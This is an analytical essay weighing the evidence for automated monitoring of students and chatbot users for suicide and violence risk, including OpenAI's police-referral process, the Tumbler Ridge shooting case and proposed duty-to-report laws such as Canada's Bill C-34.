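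The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If Beacon covered 80% of the young people in those counties and its alerts prevented half of the suicides among those it flagged, a 26.4% reduction in suicides would have required it to flag about 66% of the covered young people who would otherwise have died. The models in Spittal and colleagues' review, which used medical records, found 45%. Beacon might do better because it scans what students write the same evening, but the assumptions about coverage and prevention both seem generous.

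The study notes that causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian acknowledges this on its website, where it also writes that the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for such tools. In a press release, GoGuardian (2025) omits this limitation and calls the result part of a "proven track record". It also estimates that Beacon has kept 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Any such estimate, however precise, depends on a guess about what the students would have done without the alert.

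Sumner, a researcher at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worked with Ferguson and others to look for warning signs in data from Bark. In their 2021 paper, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, they studied 227 young people and found that those with a severe alert for suicide or self-harm were more likely to have had problems online, such as cyberbullying. Because the outcome they measured was an alert, the study may help Bark to flag students earlier, but it can't show how many of the students with severe alerts went on to attempt suicide.

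RAND's main study of these products, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), was based on interviews with school staff, parents and advocates about how the programs worked in practice, and did not test their accuracy. According to a summary by K-12 Dive, the researchers concluded that monitoring could help prevent suicide, but interviewees worried about students' private data and the lack of oversight and research on accuracy. RAND recommended that districts consult their communities and tell students and parents about the monitoring. Jessica Welburn Paige, one of the study's lead authors, discussed the risk to privacy and to vulnerable students in RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024).

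These conclusions are cautious, and work published since gives little reason for more confidence. The evidence on violence is even weaker. Beacon's study counted suicides, and school shootings are so rare that comparing 65 counties with 1,236 others would have almost no chance of detecting an effect on them. Most parents, teachers and administrators nevertheless support surveillance to detect both risks, while students are divided, according to research cited in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*.

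### How OpenAI reviews conversations

Teachers already know the millions of children that school software monitors, but OpenAI does not know ChatGPT's users personally. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

OpenAI's April 2026 statement, *Our commitment to community safety*, describes how the company handles conversations about violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, some are language models that reason about the text, and others check for known files or blocked terms. If they flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, decide that the user has broken OpenAI's rules, or pass it on for closer examination. OpenAI bans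 people who use ChatGPT to plan violence, and they can appeal.

A few cases get a deeper investigation, in which OpenAI's staff assess the risk against structured criteria. These criteria resemble the checklists that threat assessors use, but the staff can't interview the user or ask relatives whether the user owns a gun. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the staff conclude there is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

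Alerts are of little use if reviewers don't have time to read them before a planned attack. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI treats self-harm differently from threats to others. In 2025, it had ChatGPT respond with sympathy and suggest a helpline, and did not refer these cases to the police, as CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains. OpenAI has since added other people who may receive an alert, but its 2026 statement mentions telling the police only about harm to others.

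| | Self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT does | Suggests helplines, professionals or trusted people, and emergency help in the most serious cases | Refuses to help with planning, and may end the chat |
| What OpenAI looks for before telling anyone | Possible signs of acute distress | An imminent and credible risk |
| Whom OpenAI may tell | A teenager's parents, or a contact whom an adult has chosen | The police |

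The parents' alerts began in autumn 2025 and work only if a parent's account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI announced the chosen-contact feature for adults in February 2026. The two columns have also become more similar. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence, and in October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

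The difference makes sense because a suicidal adult can choose whether to accept help, and a police visit can make things worse for him. The intended victim of an attack can't act on a threat she doesn't know about. But the policy works less well when someone who plans to kill his family and then himself writes only about his own death, because he is given a helpline number and nobody warns his family.

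### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who had been writing to ChatGPT about gun violence. Reviewers read the conversations, and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

In February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, which she had once attended. She then killed herself. Some reports, including TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), count nine dead because they include her.

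On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that in June the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral. It had since relaxed that standard, so that users no longer had to discuss a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. She said the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She added that after the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second account of hers and gave it to the police.

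O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it seems to have come before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a looser standard and did not recheck a banned account that met it. Rechecking old bans whenever the criteria change would be tedious but not difficult, especially if a language model did the first reading.

O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to call the police.

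A victim's family filed the first lawsuit, accusing OpenAI of failing to report an account it had banned for violent activity, MobileSyrup reported. More lawsuits followed in September, including one by British Columbia. The province wants money for its emergency and recovery costs, including replacing the school, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats.

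The plaintiffs' most serious claim is that OpenAI employees wanted to call the police and their superiors stopped them. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, British Columbia alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling and that Altman and other senior executives refused. Other plaintiffs blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a political strategist (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies their claims.

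If the plaintiffs are right, the software and the reviewers did their jobs, and better detection would not have helped. The failure would then be like the one Trump described at Parkland, where people saw the red flags and did nothing. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers applied the standard they had, and the standard was wrong. That would reflect worse on the process, because several careful steps would have led to the wrong answer without anyone breaking a rule.

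The requirement that danger be imminent may have been the problem. The attack came about eight months after the ban. In June 2025 an attack was probably not imminent, since the shooter may not yet have decided on one. This standard suits suicide alerts, which are meant to get help to someone the same night. Many mass shooters take much longer to act, and a threat assessment team can do useful work in eight months.

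### One missed case

A lower threshold at OpenAI might not have prevented the shooting, though it seems the obvious choice in hindsight. British Columbia argues that one call would have been enough, and perhaps it would have. Police might have found guns, and a family might have got help. But officers might also have had a short conversation with a teenager who denied everything, as Finnish police did with Matti Saari.

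Even if calling the police would certainly have prevented the shooting, the case can't show where the threshold for calling should be. A threshold low enough to include the shooter would also include everyone else whose conversations were equally worrying. If there were 20 such accounts in 2025, calling the police about all of them to prevent eight deaths would be an easy decision. If there were 20,000, police would have had to investigate 19,999 other people, and the decision would be much harder. Learning more about the shooter won't reveal how many such accounts there were.

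OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could find out. It knows how many accounts it banned for violence in the same period, and it could ask experts to rank them by how alarming they were, without saying which was hers. It must also know how often reviewers recommended calling the police and how often someone overruled them. If they recommended it 30 times a year, following their advice would have been easy and ignoring it would be hard to defend, but if they recommended it 30,000 times, a senior person would have had to reject most of the recommendations. The lawsuits may make these numbers public.

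A successful referral doesn't show that the threshold is right either. If OpenAI refers a man to the police and they find a rifle and a plan for an attack, there may still be five others like him just below the threshold.

### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Based on the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had in February, that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. The true rate is likely to be a little lower, because ChatGPT probably had more users by the summer.

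If ChatGPT's users committed murder at roughly the American rate, 5 per 100,000 a year, about 11,000 of them would do so in three months. Even if each of the 200 referrals had concerned a different future murderer, OpenAI would have found only about 2% of them. Its users may be less violent than that, and most murderers probably never mention the killing to a chatbot, but there is still no reason to think the referrals catch most killers.

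The low number also limits the harm. Even if every referral was a mistake, OpenAI referred only about 200 harmless people to the police in a quarter. At that pace it would make roughly 670 referrals in ten months, fewer than the nearly 800 Gaggle alerts that officials in Lawrence dismissed in the same length of time, although a call to the police is more serious than an email to a principal. No chatbot company has reported millions of people for venting, as some critics imagine one doing.

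OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not publish the number of arrests, how many cases involved a threat to a particular person, which countries the cases came from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not publish the number of flagged conversations behind the referrals. The total could be low because reviewers are careful, few users plan violence, or a small team ran out of time.

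As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of telling ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. A court released the man after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint has some merit, because messages can easily look worse without the replies.

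In the Brazilian case, a referral may well have saved a child. But the suspect left custody on 13 August, so the police must have arrested him in June, and OpenAI's tip can't be among those it counted for July to September. The other report was about cyberstalking in Florida. We can't learn much about the 200 from either.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that the company sent to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for data. The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on violence prevention, but it has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

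### Other companies

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts two cases from press coverage of police documents. In one, a user wrote on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

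Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both messages named a target and mentioned a gun, which made them much more specific than most violent talk, so it is hard to fault Anthropic for calling the police. The delay in the first case is more worrying, because the man would have had the whole weekend to act if he had meant it. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbots, objects that Anthropic has not published the threshold it used in either case.

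Social media companies also alert law enforcement. A lawyer in Florida told Lurye about a teenage client who had joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours. Snapchat acted faster than Anthropic, but a slower response might have been better in her case.

### A duty to report

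All these companies decide for themselves when to call the police. According to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), it is uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Some people think the law should create such a duty.

The best argument for a duty to report is that the chatbot company may be the only one who knows about a threat. It has months of messages, while parents and teachers often hear nothing. It also has reasons to keep quiet, since a referral takes staff time, frightens other users and may end up in the news. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say the company they are suing kept quiet for reasons like these. A duty would make it harder for an executive worried about publicity to overrule a reviewer who fears an attack on a school.

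One precedent is the Tarasoff case of 1976, in which the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant, and has perhaps a few dozen patients. Another precedent is the American law requiring online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, which is why OpenAI makes so many of those reports. For those, the company needs to recognise an illegal image, whereas assessing a threat requires it to judge what a stranger will do.

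Opponents of a duty to report expect it to produce too many reports. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Neilson argues that companies would err on the side of caution at the expense of their users' privacy and freedom of expression, and that Canadians would have to assume that someone was monitoring their conversations. The second point is weak, because OpenAI already monitors conversations and users would be wise to assume it now. The first is stronger, because a company that can be punished for failing to report but not for a mistaken report will report anything doubtful, and the innocent people involved will bear most of the harm.

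Tennessee requires schools to report every threat of mass violence, and a 13-year-old there spent a night in jail for a joke that her classmates understood. This is one case, and many threats reported under the law may have been serious. But schools that must report a threat without waiting cannot read the rest of the conversation first.

If OpenAI referred one user in 100,000 to the police each quarter, it would make about 9,000 referrals, 45 times as many as now. Police forces could probably cope, because the referrals would be spread over many countries. But the extra 8,800 might not include many future attackers, and some users in trouble would stop confiding in ChatGPT, which might otherwise have persuaded them to get help.

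The Canadian government has proposed a milder approach in Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill is best known for its proposed ban on children under 16 using many social media sites, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). It would also make companies disclose their criteria for telling the police about dangerous users. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation, direct the user to support and offer contact with a person.

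Disclosure seems worthwhile whether or not one supports a duty, because outsiders could at least compare the companies' criteria. The guidelines will be harder to write. A narrow rule, covering threats with a named victim, a weapon and a date, would cause few false alarms. But OpenAI says its reviewers saw no such plan in June 2025, so a narrow rule would not have covered the case that led to the bill. A rule broad enough to cover that case would also cover other people who write to a chatbot about guns, and only the companies know how many there are.
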